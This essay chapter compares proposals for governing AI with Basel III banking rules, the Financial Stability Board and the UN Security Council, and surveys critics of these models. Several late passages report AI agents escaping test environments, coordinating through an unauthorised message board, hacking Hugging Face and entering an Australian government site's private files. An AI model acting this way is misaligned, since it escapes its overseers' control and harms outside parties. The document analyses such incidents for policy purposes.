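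The bank has two main ways back to 7 per cent. It can raise another 5bn of equity, or it can cut its risk-weighted assets by 71bn, to about 429bn (30 ÷ 0.07). If many banks cut their assets at once, companies cannot borrow and the recession deepens. Basel III therefore includes a counter-cyclical buffer, which regulators can raise during a credit boom and release in a slump, and a surcharge for banks whose failure would do the most damage. Economists call these tools macroprudential because they protect the system as a whole, while microprudential tools such as the basic minimum protect individual banks.

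The capital ratio depends on the risk weights, and since 2004 the Basel rules have let large banks estimate many of their own. If the bank in the example used a model that halved every weight, its risk-weighted assets would fall to 250bn and its ratio would rise from 7 to 14 per cent, although its loans would be as risky as before. The Committee later set a floor that stops banks from using their own models to reduce risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. In the example the floor is 362.5bn, so the ratio would be 9.7 per cent instead of 14, which is still higher than the original 7.

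### From a Basel standard to a binding rule

The Basel Committee publishes a draft standard, takes comments and agrees a final text by consensus. Its members are the central banks and supervisors that will have to apply the standard, so they are less likely to agree to something they could not carry out at home. Each jurisdiction then turns the standard into law. For Basel III, the European Union passed a regulation and a directive, while the American banking agencies issued rules under powers that Congress had already given them. A bank that breaks these rules is then breaking domestic law, and a national supervisor can punish it.

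A country could still agree to a standard and then write a weaker rule, so the Committee's members review one another's rules, and the Committee publishes the results with one of four grades. In December 2014 it graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, which carried no penalty.

The FSB reviews individual countries and broader themes. It recommended, for example, that Spain set up a single national channel for reporting cyber incidents, and in October 2025 it delivered a review of rules on crypto-assets to the G20 (FSB, 2025). These reviews have exposed gaps but have not closed them. In the same month, a team led by Randal Quarles, a former chair of the FSB, reported that members had not fully or consistently carried out the reforms they had agreed, though it had yet to explain why (Mondo Visione, *Incomplete Reform Implementation Leaves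 Financial System Vulnerable To Shocks, Warns FSB Chair*, 2025).

Countries can apply stronger pressure by controlling access to their markets. Since 1991, the Federal Reserve has been able to refuse a foreign bank's application to open an American branch if the bank's home country does not supervise it comprehensively. The United States has taken a similar approach to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. Under its July 2025 law, foreign issuers may enter the market if American officials judge their home countries' rules to be equivalent, according to Regulation Asia's *Financial Stability Board* news page.

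The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering group, has used this pressure most openly. In June 2000 it named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, and its members told their banks to take special care in dealing with them. It later added eight more, and by October 2006 all 23 had changed their laws enough to come off the list. Most were small economies that depended on foreign banks, so their response is weak evidence of what a large country would do.

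### The proposals to certify countries

The standard-setting body that Ho and colleagues proposed would save each national regulator from working out its own safety rules. They describe a range of ways to check compliance. The least intrusive is for states to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. FATF and the bodies for aviation and shipping go further and check whether each country has adopted good rules, and sometimes whether it enforces them. Inspections of data centres, modelled on the IAEA's, are the most intrusive option and the hardest to agree on.

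They worry about speed, since international standards take a long time to write and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may be outdated and widely available. They suggest working with faster expert bodies and letting a small group of leading states deal with urgent risks first, but warn that a group of like-minded countries may find it harder to enlist others later. The banking record is a little more encouraging. The Anglo-American deal of 1987 became a standard for the whole Basel Committee within about eighteen months, although the countries that followed were allies whose banks wanted to be in London and New York.

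*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme built around market access. States would found an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies or individual models. To be certified, a country would need rules for civilian AI that met the international minimum. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI, where they expect slower progress.

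Governments are normally tempted to leave the punishment of rule-breakers to others. Under this scheme, the international organisation could make enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. The scheme also deals with a weakness of the IAEA model, because a government with leading AI companies would not have to let foreign inspectors see the companies' secrets. National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international organisation would examine only the regulators.

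The import ban is harder to defend. Airport staff can tell which country an aircraft comes from, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. A small country would probably change its laws to keep access to the American market, but it is much less clear who could put the same pressure on the United States. A ban on exporting chips would be easier to check, because someone has to ship them, but it too would mainly affect countries that do not make their own.

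### A stability board and safety buffers

Other proposals borrow from the FSB and Basel III. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, has suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the FSB. It would operate alongside a scientific panel on AI like the one on climate change.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) sets out a much more detailed plan. It argues that current AI policy resembles banking regulation before 2008, because companies and governments test individual models and decide on individual releases, but nobody watches for dangers building up across several companies. A method for bypassing the safeguards of one company's AI agent may work on similar agents elsewhere before any single company has finished its own review. Mehta wants to begin with models that companies use internally, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

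His plan has two parts. In the first, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities or security breaches to a national clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would pass each report to a group of specialists in that threat, who would have agreed in advance what to do. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, would assess them. Neither has the power to demand such reports, so he would start with a voluntary pilot.

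In the second part, riskier models would need more safeguards, just as riskier assets require more capital. The table lists the six financial tools he adapts.

| Tool in banking | Mehta's counterpart for AI | Nearest thing that exists |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in proportion to risk-weighted assets | More testing, audits and isolation for riskier models | Nothing equivalent |
| Surcharge for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for "Systemically Important AI Institutions" | The EU AI Act's category of models with systemic risk |
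| Counter-cyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge | Nothing equivalent |
| Public disclosure | Reports on compute, safety tests and incidents | Companies' own reports on their models; some EU duties |
| Living will | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model | Earlier company promises to pause |
| Technical staff at central banks | Government units with machine-learning experts | The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the EU AI Office |

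Mehta would test the plan with exercises, such as a simulated attempt by an insider to steal a company's internal agent. Organisers would measure how quickly people sorted the reports and acted on them. These exercises resemble fire drills more than bank stress tests, which determine how much capital a bank needs and whether it must raise more. American bank regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. Mehta's clearinghouse relies more on reports, though he would give third parties the right to audit how companies score their own models.

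### No common unit of risk

To decide how many safeguards a model needs, Mehta proposes three measures. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous system yet observed in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most widely deployed system. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 10²⁶ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 × 10²⁵. Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models, because a very capable model confined to a test environment would otherwise score close to zero.

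The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. It multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and another for access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0 and access only through the public interface as 0.2, though Mehta calls these figures placeholders. Suppose a company's own team and a fully independent outside team each spend 1,000 hours on a model. If the company's team has full access but an independence weight of 0.3, it adds 300 hours to the score. The outside team, using the public interface, adds 200. Full access would raise the outside team's contribution to 1,000, which gives the company a useful incentive to grant it.

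The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, records how consistently a model behaves safely when testers put it under pressure or in unfamiliar situations.

The relative scales in the first measure cause a problem. Imagine three companies whose leading models have equal compute, an autonomy of 1 and a reach of 1, so each scores C and the total is 3C. One company then doubles its model's autonomy. That model now defines the top of the scale and still scores C, while the other two fall to half of C each. The total drops to 2C, although one model has become more dangerous and none has become safer. Mehta would use changes in the industry's total to decide when to tighten controls. He would also use test results and trends in benchmark scores, which might catch the change, but the main measure would fall as the danger rose. Bank regulators avoid this problem because a mortgage's risk weight does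 not fall when another bank makes riskier loans.

A better scale could fix that fault. A deeper difficulty is that AI precautions and the harm they are meant to prevent have no common unit, whereas bank capital and bank losses are both amounts of money. Another 5bn of equity lets a bank lose another 5bn before it fails, whatever caused the loss. Nobody can say how much harm another 500 hours of testing would prevent. Mehta's buffers are precautions and do not absorb damage as equity does. The IAEA also has a common unit, since its inspectors can compare missing plutonium with the 8 kg that might make a bomb. For AI, compute is the easiest quantity to count, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in capability and safety.

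Mehta acknowledges other gaps between banking and AI. Auditors can check that a bank's accounts balance, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts. Investors reprice a bank's shares and debt every day, and a falling price can alert supervisors, but no market prices the danger of a model. Credit booms build up over years, while AI capabilities can change within weeks or months. When a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can lend to it, but no institution could do anything comparable after a dangerous AI system had spread. Mehta also raises the objection that his plan's ratios and tiers might make it look rigorous and so reassure people falsely. He answers that a pilot is meant to test and correct these measures. That is reasonable for a research project, though a government would want the pilot's results before relying on the measures.

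Companies would also have reasons to game the scores. Mehta proposes a remedy used in banking, which is to score each model with standard tables and publish the company's own figure next to the standard one. The banks' experience suggests this would help, but only if regulators knew what the standard figure should be.

Much of the financial model does not need a common unit of risk. Congress required disclosure, insured deposits and created the SEC in 1933 and 1934, more than fifty years before the Basel Committee agreed on risk weights. The equivalents for AI are honest public reports, a duty to report incidents, examiners with legal access and plans for shutting systems down. Governments could require these now and add capital-style buffers later if someone finds a workable measure of risk.

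### The FSB's own warnings in 2026

The FSB, which others proposed copying, was itself assessing how frontier AI might affect banks. On 28 August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors before their meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, and named cyber risk as the most immediate concern. He wrote that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", and many financial firms depend on the same few technology suppliers (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). An attack on one supplier could therefore disrupt many banks at once. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, connected the letter with recent tests in which advanced models had targeted outside systems without permission.

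Bailey also wrote that many jurisdictions lack procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability*. He asked governments to make safe release a priority. The request was unusual for a financial body because it concerned the companies that build AI as well as the banks that use it. The FSB has no authority over those companies, and promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate. National and regional supervisors can go further with the firms they oversee. The European Central Bank, for example, had called on eurozone banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with the new threats.

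The letter also warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares at high prices, that a few companies made up a large part of the market, and that optimism about AI was supporting those prices. Bailey thought this combination could make a fall in the market worse. AI would be one of the causes of such a crash, but governments might well respond with new rules for lenders that did nothing about the safety of AI models.

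The FSB's more detailed work concerns how financial firms use AI. In June 2026 it published a draft of twelve practices. Its slides for a public event that July, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), described them as a reference for boards and senior managers, not an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) noted that the FSB had not designed the practices for the risks of frontier models, although some would help. Another law firm's article, Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected them to influence supervisors because they bring together what major regulators already expect. If so, examiners could change what they ask for even though the practices have no legal force.

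Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the draft understated the danger of many firms' AI systems behaving alike. The FSB had treated this mainly as a result of firms sharing suppliers. Better Markets considered it a separate threat that a single firm has little reason to manage, because most of the harm would fall on others. Mehta sees the same gap between individual and collective risk among AI developers.

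Bailey wrote to the G20 again on 12 October, before its meeting in Bangkok, in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Three days later the FSB published the final practices, with stronger advice on AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Firms should now decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also dropped its earlier suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), it still wanted firms to weigh the risks of not adopting AI, such as being less able to detect cyber attacks. The FSB revised this guidance in four months,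 much faster than the Basel Committee usually agrees a standard, but no bank has to follow it unless its own supervisor requires it.

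## The case for governing AI through the United Nations

The United Nations has 193 member states, far more than the Financial Stability Board, and its Security Council can make decisions that legally bind all of them. People who want the UN to govern AI usually have one of these advantages in mind, but the two belong to different parts of the organisation. Every state has a vote in the General Assembly, which can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council has just fifteen members, and any of the five permanent ones can veto its binding decisions.

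### What the founders learned from the League

The UN's founders wanted to avoid repeating the failure of the League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up in 1920 to prevent another war. The United States never joined, because its Senate refused to approve the treaty that created it. Almost every decision of the League's Council required the consent of all its members except any parties to the dispute under discussion. If a state went to war in breach of its promises, the others were supposed to stop trading with it, but each could decide for itself whether there had been a breach. The Council could only recommend the use of force.

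Japan seized Manchuria in 1931. The League of Nations condemned the occupation in February 1933, and a month later Japan announced that it was leaving the League. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, about fifty members imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because Britain and France hoped to keep Mussolini on their side against Germany. Italy captured the Ethiopian capital the following May, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. The officials who planned the League's successor concluded that it needed all the great powers as members, a council that could give orders, and armed forces to carry them out.

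The name "United Nations" first referred to a wartime alliance with no permanent organisation. On 1 January 1942, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China signed a Declaration by United Nations, and 22 other governments signed the next day. They promised to use their full resources against the Axis powers and not to make a separate peace. Governments were later invited to the conference that founded the permanent organisation only if they had joined the Declaration and the war by March 1945.

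American, British and Soviet officials drafted most of the plan at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. The Chinese joined only for a second round, because the Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and refused to meet with them. The delegations agreed on an assembly of all members and a small council with permanent seats for the great powers, but not on whether a great power could vote on a dispute involving itself. The Soviet Union insisted that it should always be able to.

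Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the question at Yalta in February 1945 by accepting an American compromise. A great power in a dispute would have to abstain when the council recommended a peaceful settlement, but it could still veto sanctions or the use of force, even against itself. Stalin reminded the others that the League had expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for attacking Finland. He wanted to be sure the new organisation could not be turned against his country in the same way.

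### San Francisco and the price of membership

Delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945. Many smaller states disliked the veto, and Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, proposed removing it from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Ten countries supported him, twenty opposed him and fifteen abstained. Tom Connally, a US senator and delegate, told the smaller states that if they defeated the veto, they would also have to go home and say they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

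The United Nations' *Voting System* attributes the five permanent members' veto to their key roles in establishing the organisation. Their reasons at the time were more self-interested. American officials expected the Senate to reject any charter under which other countries could vote the United States into a war. The Soviet Union expected to be outnumbered. Churchill had reasoned at Yalta that Britain could block any order to give up Hong Kong. There was also a practical argument for the veto, since using force against a great power would mean another world war.

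The four governments that sponsored the conference defended the rule in a joint statement, which the United Nations lists among the annexes to its commentary on Article 27. They argued that the permanent members would bear most of the burden of keeping the peace and could not be expected to act on a decision they had opposed. They also pointed out that only five states could now block a decision alone, whereas in the League any Council member outside the dispute could do so.

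An AI body without the United States and China would have much the same weakness as the League of Nations had without the United States. To get both countries to join, its designers would probably have to let each of them refuse the body's decisions.

Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test and six weeks before Hiroshima, and almost none of them knew that the United States was building a bomb. The founders were responding to the war itself, and they designed the Security Council to stop invasions. John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation, said in 1953 that the Charter belonged to the pre-atomic age and had been obsolete before it came into force. Nuclear weapons became a concern soon after the signing, and the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created the commission to which the United States presented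 the Baruch Plan. This order of events is easily forgotten. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* records that President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea said in the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025 that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding.

### How the Security Council decides

Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Security Council primary responsibility for peace, and under Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. Article 39 requires the Council to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it imposes sanctions or uses force. Article 41 allows measures short of force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If those would not be enough, the Council can take military action under Article 42. Article 26 also makes it responsible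 for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to the member states.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes, and all other decisions need nine votes with no permanent member voting against.

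| Vote on a substantive resolution | Result |
|---|---|
| 14 in favour, 1 permanent member against | No resolution |
| 14 in favour, 1 elected member against | Adopted |
| 11 in favour, 4 permanent members abstaining | Adopted |
| 8 in favour, 7 elected members abstaining | No resolution, one vote short |

In the third case, in January 2020, the Council adopted resolution 2504 with only one permanent member in favour, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* from The Procedure of the UN Security Council. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution it dislikes pass without voting for it.

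If the Security Council voted on a resolution requiring every country to admit inspectors to its largest data centres, the United States or China could veto it even if the other fourteen members voted in favour, and no one could override the veto. Either country could also block sanctions over an AI system that had caused serious harm abroad, even if one of its own companies had built the system and every other member supported the sanctions.

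However, a permanent member cannot use its veto to stop the Council from discussing AI. Adding a subject to the agenda is a procedural decision, and the veto does not apply to procedural decisions, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) explains.

When the permanent members agree, the Council can act faster than states can negotiate a treaty, and on matters far from conventional war. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. In April 2004 it adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. President George W. Bush had asked for such a resolution only seven months earlier. No parliament had to ratify it, although many countries were slow to pass the laws it required. Resolution 1540 is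 probably the best precedent for using the Council to govern AI, but it was aimed at groups that none of the five permanent members wanted to protect.

### A voice for countries without AI companies

Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented (Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*). *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body he appointed, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none.

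Those 118 countries are exposed to AI even if they do not build it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Many countries are also badly prepared for such an attack. Low-income countries have six teams for responding to computer security incidents, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to World Development Report figures cited by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*).

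*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) also argues that countries are writing separate rules for a technology that crosses borders, and that no country can contain or escape the risks through its own rules. It calls for a single system centred on the UN. The report came from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and it also criticises export controls on technology. It fits China's official position that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China has its own reasons to prefer the UN, where it has a veto and many friendly governments, to a group led by the United States.

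The argument from membership is a strong case for giving these countries a hearing, but a weaker one for expecting the UN to control AI companies, since the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, cannot order companies to do anything. Small countries do have some power as customers. Barbados alone could hardly persuade a company to build in an emergency switch, but a hundred countries might if they all made it a condition of buying. The UN could help them agree on that condition without needing a vote in the Security Council.

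### The panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel, has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Under its founding resolution, the panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects once a year, leaves out military uses, and does not tell governments what to do. It produced its first assessment in July 2026. People often compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Neither body has the right to inspect anything, so what the AI panel can learn about an unreleased model depends largely on what companies and outside investigators publish.

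It can also write about particular dangers between its yearly reports, and in September 2026 it published a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments that July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. The Council could start from a scientific account of an event only two months old.

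The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments and others exchange views. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Guterres said 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion of AI before, so the Dialogue has begun to fill the gap his advisers identified. Isabella Wilkinson, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House, called the creation of the two bodies "a symbolic triumph" (Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*), but neither can make rules for countries or companies.

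### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

The Council had held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and its second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting that France called for 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. France argued that AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files.

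Four outside speakers addressed the Council. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn one another of vulnerabilities (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

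Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, began with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, notification of serious incidents, and ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify each other's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for mandatory sharing of full records of what AI agents do. He was also the most worried about the power of the other companies present, and recommended open-source models to distribute that power more widely. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself in July because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

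Most of these requests do not need the Security Council. National testing institutes could agree on how to measure a model, and governments could set up an incident register through the General Assembly or outside the UN. Amodei's proposed ban comes closest to what the Council has done before, but much of the law already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits its members from developing such weapons by any means, and resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-state groups from doing so. A useful new agreement would have to add something, such as a duty on AI developers to test whether their models can help make biological weapons and to prevent any that can from doing so.

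Altman also told the Council that rival countries had come together before in the face of a powerful new technology, and had to do so again (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). The creation of the IAEA is a precedent for this, although its members insisted on limits to the agency. The founding of the UN is not a precedent, because those governments were allies against common enemies and most had never heard of the atomic bomb, which would soon divide them.

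The governments disagreed about where to make rules. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted countries to write them together within the UN and to establish a global mechanism for governing AI (尚 and 谭's Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026)). Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, asked for rigorous testing, for governments to be able to see what companies were doing, and for stronger defences against attacks that testing failed to prevent. He hoped for a single set of global principles and standards, but planned to pursue it through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

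Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He objected to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose sides, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026)). He said humans must always keep the final decision over military AI. The United States rejected any global regulatory scheme.

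### The call from Bridgetown

Two months later, on 23 November, Guterres and Mottley hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. In his opening speech, Guterres asked countries "to develop within the next year" a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). dpa-AFX reported that the summit ended with a call for countries to "begin discussions" on one. This was a weaker request, since a government could meet it without agreeing to any framework.

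The proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry these out alone. Gill said beforehand that it would be a structure on which countries could build their own arrangements, not a treaty or a regulation. This makes it easier to agree on within a year, but leaves open what would happen to a country that ignored it.

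Guterres said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for the shift of power from states to a few companies. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the deadline he set will fall in his successor's first year. He plans to recommend that his successor give particular attention to keeping AI under control (Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*).

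The table separates what was in place at the end of November 2026 from what people had only asked for.

| Function | In place | Only called for |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | The 40-member panel | An agreed definition of an AI incident |
| Discussion among governments | The Global Dialogue; Security Council meetings | Talks on a risk-management framework |
| Safety standards | Declarations that some countries and companies have signed | Common global standards for testing |
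| Incident reporting | No UN system for serious AI incidents | A shared system for reporting them |
| Verification | No UN inspectors for AI | Independent oversight; checks on commitments |
| Help for poorer countries | A UN-supported network of 27 training centres | A global fund |

Guterres had already proposed the fund, and the 27 centres cover five regions, according to WAM (2026). The declarations come from smaller groups. Before the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He wanted companies to accept its principles as a condition of access to markets. This would put the kind of pressure behind the text that financial standards have and UN recommendations usually lack.

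Britain is meanwhile working through the G20. At the end of November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the British presidency (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The compact would commit countries to keeping AI under human control, telling the public about its risks, and letting independent experts check developers' precautions. The G20 includes the United States and China, and far fewer governments would have to agree than at the UN. However, countries such as Barbados have no seat in it.

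## The case that none of these models fits AI

Many critics think the IAEA, financial regulation and the United Nations are all poor guides to governing AI. They mostly attack the comparison with the IAEA, which company leaders and politicians use most, but few claim that the agency has failed. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) called the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They thought the same approach would not work for AI because the technologies are so different.

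The table sets out the critics' four main arguments, each with a premise about AI, a premise about institutions and a conclusion.

| Premise about AI | Premise about institutions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The same model can do harmless and harmful work | Inspectors need a line between permitted and forbidden uses | Controls on AI would burden every use |
| Private companies build nearly all the leading models | Treaties bind states | A treaty would not reach the people doing the work |
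| AI has caused no harm comparable to Hiroshima | Governments accept strict controls only when they agree on the danger | They will not accept such controls on AI |
| AI changes within months | International bodies take years to write and revise rules | The rules would be out of date when they took effect |

The premises about AI are mostly right. The premises about institutions are historical claims, and several of them are doubtful.

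### A technology with too many uses

A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium itself. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that the United States has sought such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. They see no similar division in AI, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Controls on nuclear material therefore leave most of the economy unaffected, whereas a rule for AI models could affect hospitals, banks and software companies.

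Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in the essay *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never so clear. She finds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where that line lies. Governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make new reactor fuel, so Klyman and Piliero are wrong to say that extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose.

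Governments could negotiate nuclear limits partly because they could state them in measurable quantities, such as the percentage of uranium-235. The nearest equivalent for AI is a threshold of training compute. OpenAI's leaders and Belfield both proposed thresholds that would exempt most models, which answers much of the complaint that regulation would be burdensome. But AI Frontiers points out that freely available models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. A high threshold might therefore cover the systems people most fear losing control of but do little about fraud or automated weapons.

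Some critics go further and say that AI is too varied for any one institution to govern. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, found this "important but not entirely convincing". Many countries have energy and environment ministries, although those subjects have no exact boundaries. An AI body could likewise cover only a few related dangers, or only the hardware. Finance is a better counterexample, because banks lend to every kind of business and supervisors regulate the bank without having to approve everything its borrowers do with the money. The argument from AI's many uses therefore counts mainly against the nuclear model.

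AI Frontiers also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty could divide countries into those with advanced AI and those without, as the NPT does with nuclear weapons. The argument doesn't apply to banking rules, which already work on a sliding scale. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. OpenAI's leaders proposed their agency specifically for superintelligence, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether it is coming.

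### Companies in the lead

Governments controlled most of the dangerous nuclear technology in the mid-1950s. But in 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. An AI treaty between governments might therefore seem to bind the wrong parties.

But governments often make treaties about what companies do. A state that places all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards must include material in privately owned power stations. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states are responsible for what their companies do in space, and Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule for AI. Financial regulators have dealt with private companies from the start, so the argument hardly applies to that model.

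The American government has already exercised power over AI companies. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reported that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the administration had delayed the release of the company's Mythos model. A government that can delay a model's release can probably also require the company to admit inspectors.

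A better version of the argument is about knowledge. Cihon and colleagues note that governments find it harder to agree on a new technology when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more about it than officials do. Both are true of AI. They also warn that a single global body would let companies concentrate their lobbying in one place. Spreading the work across several bodies does not solve this, since the richest companies and countries can afford to send people to every meeting. Any of the three models would need officials with enough technical knowledge to question what companies tell them.

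### No agreed catastrophe

In June 2023, Afina and Lewis wrote that there was "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential and catastrophic risk. They feared that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harms already affecting ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Klyman and Piliero, who accept that AI poses catastrophic risks, noted that it had not yet caused mass deaths.

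Since then, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has shown that developers can lose control of their systems and that this can harm outsiders. The attack did not show that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war, and governments still disagree about whether it could.

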